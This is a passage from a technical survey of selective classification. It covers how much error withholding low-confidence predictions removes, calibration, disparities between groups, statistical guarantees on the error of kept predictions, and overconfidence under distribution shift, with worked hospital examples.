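Rabanser and Papernot define the selective classification gap as the ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy at a given coverage. They bound this gap by a sum of five terms. Let *q(x)* be the probability that the model's prediction on *x* is correct, which is 1 − *r(x)* under 0-1 loss, and let *q\*(x)* be the same probability for the best possible prediction.

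| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Label noise | Average of 1 − *q\*(x)* over the kept inputs |
| Model limits | Average of *q\*(x)* − *q(x)* over the kept inputs |
| Ranking error | Average of *q(x)* over the same number of inputs with the highest *q(x)*, minus its average over the kept inputs |
| Sampling error | A constant times √(ln(1/*δ*)/*n*), for *n* test cases and a bound that holds with probability 1 − *δ* |
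| Remainder | Imperfect training, distribution shift, tied scores and noise in setting the threshold |

The second row differs from Rabanser and Papernot's printed formula, which compares *q(x)* with the probability of one fixed class. For a patient with a 10% risk of death, their formula assigns an error of 0.8 to a prediction of survival, even though that is the best possible prediction. The version in the table matches their description of the term as the model's distance from the best possible rule.

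The terms overlap, so the bound is not an exact split. Label noise and model limits add up to the error rate of the kept predictions, and the gap can't be larger than that. Leaving sampling error aside, these two terms are therefore already a valid bound, and adding the ranking error makes it looser. An exact split needs only two parts:

$$\text{gap}=\big[\overline{\text{acc}}(c)-\text{best achievable accuracy}\big]+\text{ranking error},$$

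where the best achievable accuracy is that of a score that ranks inputs by *q(x)*. The first part is there because the ideal curve assumes a score that knows which predictions will turn out wrong, and no score can know this if the outcomes are partly random.

Suppose the true chance of error at the hospital is 5% for each of the 80 confident predictions and 30% for each of the 20 uncertain ones. At 80% coverage, the accuracy is 95% and the gap is 5 percentage points. None of that gap is ranking error, so no other score based on the same information would reduce it. If the hospital withheld predictions for 20 patients chosen at random, the gap would be 10 points, of which 5 would be ranking error. The five-term bound would be at least 15 points, because it would count those 5 points twice.

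The sampling term probably understates the sampling error at low coverage, because the accuracy of the kept predictions is estimated from the kept cases alone. With 1,000 test cases and 10% coverage, an observed accuracy of 95% is based on 100 predictions and has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

### Experiments on noise and model size

Rabanser and Papernot varied the sources of error one at a time. On synthetic data shaped like two interlocking crescents, they increased the noise until the crescents overlapped, and the accuracy curve fell at each step. A small neural network came closer to the ideal curve than logistic regression, which can only separate the classes with a straight line. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the curve was lower for images that human labelers disagreed about more.

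On CIFAR-100, the gap averaged over all coverages was 0.086 for a small convolutional network, 0.033 for ResNet-18 and 0.031 for the larger WideResNet-50. For Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, the average gap fell from 0.114 with 4 billion parameters to 0.091 with 12 billion on the multiple-choice questions in ARC-Challenge, and from 0.107 to 0.082 on those in MMLU.

A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a better ranking, because a more accurate model has fewer errors to rank. If a score ranks predictions at random, the error rate is 1 − *a* at every coverage. The ideal curve has an average error rate of 1 − *a* + *a* ln *a*, so the average gap of a random ranking is −*a* ln *a*. The accuracy of the Gemma models makes the comparison possible:

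| Test | Model size | Accuracy | Average gap | Gap of a random ranking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 35% |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 35% |
| MMLU | 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 35% |
| MMLU | 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 37% |

Relative to a random ranking, the larger model's uncertainty score separated errors from correct answers no better than the smaller model's did. The larger model's gap was smaller because it made fewer errors.

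The experiment on noisy questions sorted MMLU questions by how well people and language models agreed on them. The smaller model's average gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. A random ranking's gap averages at most 0.368, whatever the accuracy, so on the noisiest questions the model's confidence ranked its answers only slightly better than chance, if at all. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the difference between the quarters to label noise, but disagreement can also mean that a question is hard, which is a limit of the model.

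### Why better calibration rarely improves the ranking

With two classes, temperature scaling changes the larger probability to 1/(1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)), where *d* is the difference between the two raw scores and *T* is the scaling number. This probability rises with *d* for any positive *T*, so scaling doesn't change the ranking of patients by probability or the risk-coverage curve.

With three or more classes, predictions can swap places. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one input has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. The model is more confident about the first (0.576 against 0.512), but with *T* = 3 it is more confident about the second (0.428 against 0.411). They argue that such swaps are very rare because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. That doesn't follow, since a pair can stay swapped at all the temperatures beyond the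 crossing. Their measurements are better evidence. Rabanser gives the average gap and the expected calibration error for each method on CIFAR-100:

| Method | Small network: gap | Calibration error | ResNet-18: gap | Calibration error | WideResNet-50: gap | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
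| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Average of five networks | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed nearly all the calibration error but barely changed the gap. Averaging five networks left more calibration error but reduced the gap by a quarter. Self-adaptive training, which relabels doubtful examples during training, reduced the gap a little. The last two methods also change the predictions, so some of their benefit may come from making fewer errors.

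Some recalibration methods make the ranking of predictions by confidence worse. Histogram binning gives every prediction within a range of confidence the same new value, so a hospital that needs to withhold half of the predictions in that range has to choose them at random.

Calibration matters when a hospital sets its threshold from the losses for errors and withheld predictions, as Chow's rule requires. Suppose a model estimates a 0.015% chance of error for each of 80 confident predictions and 7.3% for each of 20 uncertain ones, when the true figures are 5% and 30%. If an error has a loss of 1 and withholding has a loss of 0.1, the hospital keeps every prediction because both estimates are below 10%, and its average loss is 0.10. Temperature scaling with *T* = 3 corrects both estimates. The hospital then withholds the 20 uncertain predictions, and its average loss falls to 0.06.

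### When withholding widens the differences between groups

A ranking that works well on average can fail within a group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed this on five datasets in which a misleading feature often accompanies the right answer. In one, a network checks chest X-rays for fluid around the lungs. Doctors commonly treat this with a chest tube, so the network can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to miss fluid in patients without a tube, some of whom may not have been diagnosed yet.

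To explain the effect, Jones and colleagues give each prediction a signed confidence, which is positive if the prediction is correct and negative if it is wrong. A threshold *t* withholds everything between −*t* and *t*, leaving the correct predictions above *t* and the wrong ones below −*t*. They prove that if a group's signed confidence has a symmetric distribution that meets a mild condition on its shape, accuracy rises with the threshold when the model is right about at least half of the group, and falls when it is right about fewer. Normal distributions meet the condition. With a standard deviation of 1, three groups might look like this:

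| Mean signed confidence | Accuracy with no threshold | Accuracy at *t* = 1 | Coverage at *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

In the last group, the more confident the model is, the more often it is wrong. If that group is small, average accuracy still rises, which hides the problem. The middle group benefits from the threshold, but its gap with the first group widens from 24 to 27 percentage points.

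On real datasets, Jones and colleagues found that withholding more predictions sometimes raised accuracy in the worst group and sometimes lowered it. It fell on CelebA, where the model identifies hair colour and the misleading feature is gender. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the misleading feature is a negation word. Reducing coverage, the share of predictions the model keeps, from 100% to 50% raised accuracy there from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst. On the other three datasets, including the X-rays, accuracy in the worst group rose at some coverage levels and fell at others.

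The accuracy gap between groups might unavoidably widen when they start with different accuracies, so Jones and colleagues compared each model with a reference that keeps the same numbers of correct and wrong predictions but selects them without regard to group. The worst group did substantially worse under the real models. The problem largely disappeared when they trained the networks to minimize the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. Accuracy in the worst group then improved consistently as coverage fell, but this training requires knowing each example's group.

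According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), disparities also arise because uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups. This mainly lowers those groups' coverage, whereas confident errors lower a group's accuracy even when coverage is equal. Coverage isn't always uneven, though. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examines models that predict students' answers, with a threshold that withholds 20% of predictions overall. The models withheld 19–22% for girls, boys and students of unspecified gender, but the rate varied more by age, from 15–18% in school years 5 to 8 to 22–29% in years 9 to 11.

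The choice of score can also change which groups lose coverage. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three models that classify an image by comparing it with descriptions such as "a photo of a waterbird". They used Waterbirds, one of the five datasets discussed earlier, which shows land and water birds against matching or mismatched backgrounds. When they measured confidence as the difference between the two highest class scores and aimed for 80% coverage, the worst-served group's coverage was 13 to 22 percentage points below the average. A mismatched background can reduce this difference even when the bird is clear. Using the highest class score alone cut the shortfall to 4 to 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points.

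This remedy did not carry over to NICO++, a dataset of 60 kinds of object in six settings. There, the highest class score raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points, and for one of the three models it didn't reduce the coverage shortfall at all. Sahoo and colleagues point out that adding random noise to a score makes coverage more even but increases errors. For the model whose shortfall didn't shrink, the original score with added noise did at least as well as the highest class score on both coverage and overall error. They also found no clear evidence on NICO++ that either score treated the worst setting worse than the group-blind reference did, so the pattern that Jones and colleagues found is not universal.

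An uncertainty threshold can't remove confident errors in a disadvantaged group, but a separate check might. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) propose a method that finds groups with suspiciously different predictions and compares each member with similar people inside and outside a favoured reference group. If a confident prediction fails this comparison, the method can withhold it and send it, with an explanation, to a human reviewer. If an uncertain prediction fails, the method reverses it without review, because Lenders and colleagues expect such predictions to be wrong. This reversal is risky because, if the model's probabilities are correct for these people, even an uncertain prediction between two outcomes is right at least half the time, and reversing it would add errors.

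## Guaranteeing the error rate of the predictions that are kept

A hospital can estimate how often the predictions it keeps will be wrong by using labelled cases that played no part in building the model or the uncertainty score. A good ranking alone doesn't provide this error rate. With enough of these labelled cases, the hospital can put a limit on the rate, whatever the quality of the score.

### A limit for one fixed threshold

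Suppose the hospital fixes its threshold in advance and applies it to past patients whose outcomes it knows. It keeps 1,000 predictions, and 5 of them are wrong. If kept predictions have a true error rate of *b* and the patients are independent, the chance of *k* errors or fewer among *n* of them is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j}.$$

The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *b* that makes this chance 5%. For 5 errors among 1,000 kept cases, it is about 1.05%. If the true rate were higher, 5 or fewer errors would occur less than 5% of the time. With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − *b*)^*n* = 0.05, so the limit for 300 kept cases is about 1%.

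The score affects this calculation only by determining which predictions the hospital keeps. The calculation doesn't require the score to be calibrated or even to rank predictions better than chance.

### The price of choosing a threshold

Most hospitals would rather try several thresholds and use the loosest one that passes. Each threshold's limit has up to a 5% chance of being below the true error rate, so the chance that at least one limit is too low can be much higher. The simplest correction divides the 5% among the thresholds. With 20 thresholds, the hospital calculates each limit at 99.75% confidence, and the chance that at least one is too low is at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%. For 5 errors among 1,000 predictions, this raises the limit from 1.05% to about 1.5%.

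The hospital has to count every threshold it tried, and it can't choose which thresholds to try using the same labelled cases it tests them on. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, simulated what happens when information from those cases leaks into the set-up. Their guarantee should have failed in at most 10% of trials, but with the leak it failed in 24.8% of 1,000 trials.

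Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied this kind of guarantee to modern neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Their procedure sorts the labelled cases by confidence and tests the threshold in the middle. If the binomial limit at that threshold is below the target, it tries a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. Each step halves the range, so 5,000 cases need 13 steps, and the procedure divides the allowed chance of failure equally among them. It returns the last threshold and its limit, and this limit can be above the target if the confidence score is poor.

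They tested the procedure on image classifiers, using half of the held-out images to set the threshold and the other half to check it. They allowed a 0.1% chance of failure. The error rate on the second half was below the target in every experiment. However, the limits they printed are tighter than their formula gives for the error counts implied by their tables:

| Task | Target | Images kept in the check | Error rate in the check | Printed limit | Limit from the formula |
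|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 79% | 0.92% | 0.99% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 45% | 4.1% | 4.99% | 6.1% |
| ImageNet, right answer among the top five guesses | 2% | 59% | 1.9% | 2.00% | 2.3% |

On CIFAR-10, for instance, the procedure kept about 3,911 images and misclassified 31 of them. Even without dividing by 13, the upper limit on the error rate at 99.9% confidence is about 1.3%. The thresholds evidently worked well on new images, but the data don't support the printed limits at the stated confidence.

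The proof also has a gap because it treats the 13 thresholds as fixed in advance, when each depends on the results of earlier tests and therefore on the labels. Dividing by 13 may therefore not be enough to guarantee the error rate.

A hospital can avoid both the gap and the division by testing a list of thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first failure. It can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test. Because the order doesn't depend on the labels, the chance of this is at most 5%, even if every test uses the full 5%. However, a very strict threshold keeps few cases and may fail for lack of data. To certify an error rate of 1% at 95% confidence, the first threshold has to keep at least 299 labelled cases, even if all of them are predicted correctly.

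### A poor score lowers coverage

Suppose a model is wrong for 100 of 1,000 labelled patients, and the hospital wants an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. It tests three thresholds in order, first with a good score and then with a poor one:

| Cases kept | Errors, good score | Limit | Errors, poor score | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 3.1% | 4 | 4.5% |
| 500 | 8 | 2.9% | 30 | 8.1% |
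| 800 | 20 | 3.6% | Not tested | |

The hospital can certify an error rate below 5% with either score, but it keeps 80% of the predictions with the good score and 20% with the poor one. A random score would leave the error rate at 10% at every threshold, so the hospital would almost always have to withhold everything.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiments show that the choice of score can greatly affect the error rate. They compared the largest class probability with the variance across repeated runs of the network, each with some units randomly switched off. When 60% of predictions on ImageNet were kept, the error rate was 10% with the largest class probability and more than 20% with the variance. A hospital aiming for a 10% error rate would therefore have to keep far fewer predictions if it used the variance.

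### Limiting average loss

Binomial limits apply to errors that either happen or don't. Conformal risk control, introduced in the first section, also covers losses of different sizes, as long as there is a known maximum *B*. Let *L*ᵢ(*λ*) be the loss on labelled case *i* at threshold *λ*, where a higher *λ* is stricter. The method uses the loosest threshold for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)+B\Big)\le\alpha,$$

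where *α* is the target for the average loss.

Suppose a hospital has 999 labelled patients and a target of 0.05, and counts a loss of 1 whenever it keeps a wrong prediction. It can allow 49 such errors among these patients. The extra *B*, here 1, is the largest possible loss on the next patient.

If the hospital also knew the next patient's outcome, it could choose the loosest threshold at which the average loss over all 1,000 patients was at most 0.05. Under exchangeability, any of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the new one, so the new patient's expected loss would be at most 0.05. The threshold the hospital actually uses is at least as strict, because the hospital assumes the worst possible loss for that patient when choosing it. A stricter threshold never raises this loss, so the limit still holds.

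The maximum loss has a large effect on the result. If a single error could produce a loss of 100, the formula would exceed 0.05 at every threshold, even with no observed losses, because 100/1,000 is 0.1. The method therefore doesn't cover log loss, which has no maximum, unless the hospital caps it.

This version limits the share of *all* patients who receive a wrong prediction, which is the generalized risk from the first section. If the hospital keeps 20% of its predictions, a limit of 5% allows a quarter of the kept predictions to be wrong. A doctor who relies on them needs a limit on selective risk instead.

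### Turning selective risk into a single average

Selective risk is a ratio whose numerator and denominator both change with the threshold, so a stricter threshold can raise it. In the previous section's example, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 lowered accuracy from 91.4% to 85%. The last step of the proof above therefore fails for selective risk.

The ratio can at least be replaced by an average. Let *A* be 1 if the system keeps the prediction and 0 if it withholds it, and let *L* be the loss of the prediction. Then

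$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[AL]}{\mathbb{E}[A]}\le\alpha\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\mathbb{E}[AL+\alpha(1-A)]\le\alpha,$$

provided the system keeps some predictions. To get from left to right, multiply by E[*A*] and add *α*(1 − E[*A*]) to both sides.

The expression on the right is the total expected loss when withholding a prediction incurs a loss of *α*. Selective risk is therefore at most *α* exactly when using the system is no worse than withholding every prediction at that loss. In the first section's example, the hospital kept 80 predictions, of which 4 were wrong, and withheld 20. If withholding a prediction incurs a loss of 0.05, the total expected loss is (4 + 0.05 × 20)/100 = 0.05, the same as for withholding everything. The selective risk is 4/80, which is also 0.05.

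A stricter threshold can still either raise or lower the new loss, because withholding a wrong prediction lowers the loss on that case from 1 to *α*, while withholding a correct one raises it from 0 to *α*.

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show how badly the original method can fail on losses of this kind. In their example, every threshold but the strictest has the same expected loss *p*, which is above the target, and the observed losses at different thresholds are independent. The strictest has no loss. The method takes the first threshold that looks good enough, so with many thresholds it will probably find a bad one that looks good by luck. If *q* is the chance that a given bad threshold passes and there are *m* of them, the expected loss is

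$$p\,[1-(1-q)^m].$$

Suppose *p* is 0.15, the target is 0.10 and there are 100 labelled cases. A bad threshold then passes 5.5% of the time. With 10 bad thresholds the expected loss is 0.065, which meets the target, but with 100 it is 0.149. With 1,000 labelled cases, a bad threshold passes about one time in a million, and even 100 of them add almost nothing to the expected loss. This example is harsher than most applications, because real thresholds share most of their kept cases and so give strongly correlated results.

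Aldirawi and colleagues prove that, for independent cases and losses between 0 and 1, the method exceeds its target by at most

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m)}{2n}}+\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2m)}},$$

if the strictest of the *m* thresholds meets the target. With 100 thresholds, *D* is 0.056 for 1,000 labelled cases and 0.018 for 10,000. Doubling the number of thresholds to 200 raises the second figure only to 0.019. They also prove that, in the worst case, the excess really is of order √(ln *m*/*n*), so a cleverer proof wouldn't remove it.

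A hospital could compensate by aiming for *α* − *D*. However, the proof then requires the strictest threshold to have an expected loss of at most *α* − *D*, and for selective risk, withholding everything has a loss of exactly *α*. The hospital would need a threshold that it already knew had a lower expected loss.

The excess also grows when converted back into selective risk, because it is divided by the coverage. At 50% coverage, an excess of 0.018 allows the selective risk to be 0.036 above its target.

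A correction based on the data can be much smaller. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* measures how far the chosen threshold moves when one labelled case is removed. If it moves past at most *K* cases in the ranking, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most

$$\beta=\frac{2\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}.$$

For *α* = 0.1, 1,000 labelled cases and an average *K* of 3, *β* is 0.0054. *K* tends to be small when changing the threshold moves the error rate sharply across the target. If the error rate stays near the target over a wide range of thresholds, removing one case can move the threshold a long way. A poor ranking can therefore weaken this guarantee, but not the binomial one. The paper's formula for selective accuracy subtracts *β* without dividing it by the coverage, which makes the guarantee look stronger than it is.

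The paper tests the method on ImageNet with 1,000 labelled images and a target accuracy of 90%. Without a correction, accuracy on the kept images was just below 90%. Resampling the labelled images gave an estimated *β* of 0.006, and correcting for it brought accuracy to just above 90%. *Learn then Test*, which gives a high-probability guarantee, withheld more predictions. The paper leaves a proof that such estimates of *β* are reliable to future work.

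### Deciding case by case

Instead of searching over thresholds, Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, use the labelled cases to give each new case an e-value. This is a non-negative number *E* for which the average of *L* × *E* is at most 1, where *L* is the still unknown loss, between 0 and 1. A high e-value is evidence that the prediction is safe to keep.

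Suppose the system keeps a prediction only if *E* is at least 1/*α*. For a kept prediction, *αE* is at least 1, so the loss *L* is at most *αLE*. A withheld prediction adds no loss. The loss from kept predictions, averaged over all cases, is therefore at most *α*.

A stricter rule limits the average loss per kept prediction. In a batch of *m* patients, the system keeps *k* predictions only if each has an e-value of at least *m*/(*αk*). A kept patient with loss *L* and e-value *E* adds *L*/*k* to the average, and this amount is at most *αLE*/*m*. Summing this bound over all *m* patients gives an expected average loss of at most *α*.

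Which limit a hospital should use depends on its aim. With *α* = 0.02 and 1,000 patients, the first limit allows an expected total loss of 20, whether the hospital keeps 900 predictions or 100. This suits a hospital that wants to limit its total loss. The second limit caps the average loss of the kept predictions at 0.02, which suits a doctor who has to rely on them. But a batch with no kept predictions counts as zero loss, so if the hospital keeps none on half of all days, the average loss on the other days could be 0.04.

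Both limits hold for any score. Bai and Jin also apply them to losses that vary in size, such as the money a company wastes on an inactive drug candidate or the squared error in a predicted length of stay.

### Certifying risk and coverage together

A hospital can meet any limit on selective risk by keeping almost none of its predictions. Yu and Liu therefore certify an upper limit on selective risk, a lower limit on coverage, and a lower limit on the system's utility, which is the value of the kept predictions minus the penalty for withholding the rest. All three limits hold simultaneously at a chosen confidence level, even after the procedure picks the best setting from a fixed list.

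For selective risk, the procedure tests whether the average of *A*(*L* − *α*) is below zero, which is the same condition as before with *α* subtracted from both sides. The test uses a bound that is tighter when *A*(*L* − *α*) varies little between cases. For coverage, the procedure uses the binomial calculation in the other direction. It then selects the setting with the highest certified utility among those that pass both tests. If none passes, it reports that it can't certify anything.

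Their condition on the amount of labelled data is demanding:

$$n\ge\frac{32\ln(32m/\delta)}{\pi_{\min}},$$

where *m* is the number of settings, *δ* the allowed chance of failure and π_min the lowest acceptable coverage. For 35 settings, a 5% chance of failure and a minimum coverage of 1%, this comes to about 32,000 cases.

Yu and Liu met this condition on ImageNet with 33,000 images and certified an average loss of at most 0.05 for three networks, with highest certified coverages of 27.5%, 80.5% and 82.9%. Their settings also controlled how many candidate labels the system returned, so these figures don't mean that a single label was right 95% of the time. A standard bound based only on the range of the loss certified nothing, but a version that used the observed coverage instead of the 1% minimum reached the same highest coverage for all three networks. The new method outperformed this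 version at stricter settings. For the weakest network, it certified 21 of the 35 settings, compared with 7 for the improved bound.

The new method succeeded more clearly on COCO, a collection of photographs in which the task is to label every pixel. The loss was the share of wrong pixels, with a limit of 10%. Across 30 random splits of the data, the new method certified a median coverage of 22%, while the range-based bound certified none. The new method couldn't certify any coverage on one split, but on the other 29 the error on test images was within the limit.

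The range-based bound did better on ADE20K, a smaller collection where the loss was either 0 or 1 and varied more between images, certifying 4 to 11 percentage points more coverage. That experiment also used only 1,500 labelled images, fewer than the 2,712 that the theorem requires. Even on ImageNet, a simpler limit on selective risk alone was about a third tighter than the one obtained when guaranteeing three quantities. A hospital that only needs to limit errors is probably better off with the simpler calculation.

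### Separate limits for missed cases and false alarms

An overall error rate can hide a high rate of missed disease. If 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, a model that calls everyone healthy has an error rate of only 5%. Certifying each kind of error separately solves this problem, but the number of ill patients then determines how tight the limit on missed cases can be. If the model misses none of the 50, that limit is 5.8% at 95% confidence, however many healthy patients the hospital adds.

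Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, look for the model that withholds the fewest predictions while keeping the error rate for each class within a limit. They train one rule to mark patients who could be healthy and another to mark patients who could be ill. If both rules mark a patient, the system withholds its prediction. To miss fewer ill patients while still meeting the limit for healthy ones, the system has to mark more people as possibly ill, which increases the overlap between the rules and so the number of predictions withheld.

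They compared this with a method that Lei published in 2014, which estimates the class probabilities first and then sets thresholds. The limit was 5% for each class, and the results are averages over ten runs. For the new method, they are for the version that usually withheld least:

| Task | Withheld by Lei's method | Withheld by the new method | Errors in the two classes, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
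| Spinal disorders | 35% | 26% | 4.7% and 5.4% |
| Gamma rays from telescope data | 60% | 43% | 4.2% and 4.9% |
| Nasal and oral vowels | 56% | 45% | 5.5% and 4.8% |
| Faults in electric motors | 28% | 2% | 4.4% and 5.4% |

The new method withheld fewer predictions on all four tasks, but three of its eight average error rates were slightly above 5%. On the spinal data, the error rates also varied between runs with a standard deviation of almost 4 percentage points, so a single run could exceed the limit by a wide margin. The theory allows for this because it guarantees each limit only up to a slack, which shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training cases in that class. A hospital that needs a firm limit should check the finished system on new labelled patients with the binomial calculation.

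Kalan and colleagues count errors as a share of all patients in a class, including those whose predictions the system withholds. Suppose 100 patients are ill, and the system withholds 80 of their predictions and wrongly calls 5 of the other 20 healthy. The error rate for the class is 5%, which would meet a 5% limit, but the error rate among the ill patients whose predictions were kept is 25%.

### Patients and groups that the average hides

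None of these guarantees limits the risk for an individual. Even with a certified error rate of 1.05%, the kept predictions for some group of cases may be wrong half the time, as long as those cases are rare enough.

The overall limit also doesn't apply to each group of patients separately. Suppose all 5 errors among the 1,000 kept predictions are in a group of 25 patients with an unusual medical history. The error rate in that group is 20%, but the overall limit is still correct. The hospital can calculate a separate limit for each group it lists in advance, with a correction for the number of groups, but the limits for small groups are loose. For a group of 25 patients with no errors, the limit at 95% confidence is still 11%. The hospital has no limit for a group that it didn't list or whose members the records don't identify.

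The guarantees also depend on exchangeability. If the patient population changes, the hospital needs new labelled cases, because the old limit may no longer hold even on average.

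## Confident errors on unfamiliar and manipulated inputs

A model that is accurate on its training population can make confident errors when its inputs change. An uncertainty threshold doesn't filter out these errors, and the certificates in the previous section don't cover them because those certificates assume exchangeability.

### How a model becomes wrong and certain at once

One cause of confident errors is extrapolation. Suppose a model computes the log-odds of death as −3 + 0.5 × creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, and was trained on data from a hospital that measures creatinine in mg/dL. A patient with a value of 1 gets a predicted risk of 7.6%. A second hospital uses µmol/L, so it records the same patient's value as 88. The log-odds are then 41, which puts the predicted risk at almost 100%, and if the patient survives, the log loss is 41. The entropy of the prediction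 is close to zero because the model has extended a trend far beyond the values in its training data. ReLU networks extrapolate in the same way, as an earlier section explained.

A feature can also lose its meaning while keeping ordinary values. The network from an earlier section, for example, detects chest tubes when it should detect fluid around the lungs. Suppose 2% of the training patients without a tube had fluid. An emergency department X-rays its patients before anyone inserts a tube, and 20% of them have fluid. The network still gives each of them a 2% chance of having fluid. Its self-estimate of log loss is 0.098, but its actual log loss is 0.80. No single image looks unusual, so there is no reason for an uncertainty score computed from one image to rise.

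Disagreement among sampled models exposes a mistake only if some of the models don't make it. Networks trained on the same X-rays would probably all learn to use the tube as a cue. Five versions of the creatinine model with slopes from 0.4 to 0.6 would all give the patient a probability of death close to 1.

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared many uncertainty methods on shifted data. Averaging separately trained networks generally worked best, but every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift increased, according to the summary in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022).

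### Withholding on corrupted images

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found the same pattern in newer models. They tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one used random features. Without changing the encoders, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of each, using four collections of remote-sensing images. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

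On clean images, withholding the least confident tenth of predictions raised accuracy. The gain shrank to zero as corruption worsened, and for a few encoders it became slightly negative, which means the withheld predictions were more accurate than the kept ones.

Part of this decline is arithmetic. When most predictions are wrong, even a perfect ranking can't gain much by withholding a tenth of them, since accuracy can rise from *a* to at most *a*/0.9. The average gap from the ideal accuracy curve, compared with the gap of a random ranking, is a better measure of what happened to the ranking:

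| Cloud | Accuracy | Largest possible gain from withholding 10% | Average gap | Gap of a random ranking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 9.3 points | 0.038 | 0.146 | 26% |
| Severity 3 | 34% | 3.8 points | 0.187 | 0.367 | 51% |
| Severity 5 | 15% | 1.7 points | 0.201 | 0.285 | 71% |

The ratios are rough and somewhat too low, because they use accuracies averaged over encoders and datasets. By these ratios, the ranking got much worse under cloud but remained better than chance.

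Withholding predictions below a fixed confidence threshold is riskier than withholding a fixed share of predictions, because it works only if confidence falls along with accuracy. Under the heaviest cloud, the encoders' expected calibration error ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, and nearly all of them were overconfident. Lehmann and colleagues also counted wrong predictions with confidence above 0.9 on images whose features the corruption had moved by more than the median amount. These made up about 10% of all predictions on average. The figure was 14% for encoders trained on satellite or aerial images and 6% for those trained on photographs.

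A possible explanation is that the features from the satellite and aerial encoders changed less under corruption, so they gave the classifier little indication of it. The evidence is only correlational. The features of one encoder, Panopticon, changed similarly little, but it had the fewest of these confident errors. The two groups of encoders also differ in architecture and training.

The usual remedies did little. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, left the average calibration error of the satellite and aerial encoders at 0.40 under moderate cloud. Averaging five classifiers reduced the error in some conditions but increased it for one encoder under the heaviest cloud. All five used the same encoder, so they could differ only in how they classified its features. A Gaussian process classifier, which represents uncertainty about its own parameters, roughly halved the overconfidence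 under heavy cloud but tripled the calibration error on clean images.

Rabanser and Papernot also tested withholding on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test slides come from a different hospital than the training slides. Both shifts widened the gap between the accuracy curve and the ideal one. They conclude that withholding no longer picks out the easy inputs. But a drop in accuracy can widen this gap even if the ranking is no worse, as the comparison of Gemma models showed, and their curves don't separate the two effects.

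Confidence scores can also remain useful for ranking answers while their level becomes misleading. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Google's Gemini model answered questions about videos using a third as many frames. Stricter thresholds still lowered the error rate, but the model's confidence changed only modestly. A threshold chosen with all the frames would therefore keep too many answers.

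### Missing data and drift over time

Whether withholding helps under shift also depends on what the uncertainty score measures. Doku tested this on MovieLens, a dataset of 100,000 film ratings, with a model that predicts a user's rating of a film. In one test the users were new, and the confidence score was the number of ratings the film already had. In another, the model learned from early ratings and predicted later ones, and the score was the smaller of the user's and the film's rating counts. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the kept predictions, so lower is better:

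| Share withheld | New users, by count | Later ratings, by count | Later ratings, at random | Later ratings, by disagreement of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.026 | 1.008 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.028 | 1.001 |

For new users, the error fell each time more predictions were withheld, because films with few ratings are hard to predict and the count identifies them. For later ratings, using the count helped a little at first by removing the pairs with the least data. Beyond 10% it increased the error, and by 25% the error was higher than with random withholding. A user with hundreds of old ratings seems easy to predict even if their taste has changed.

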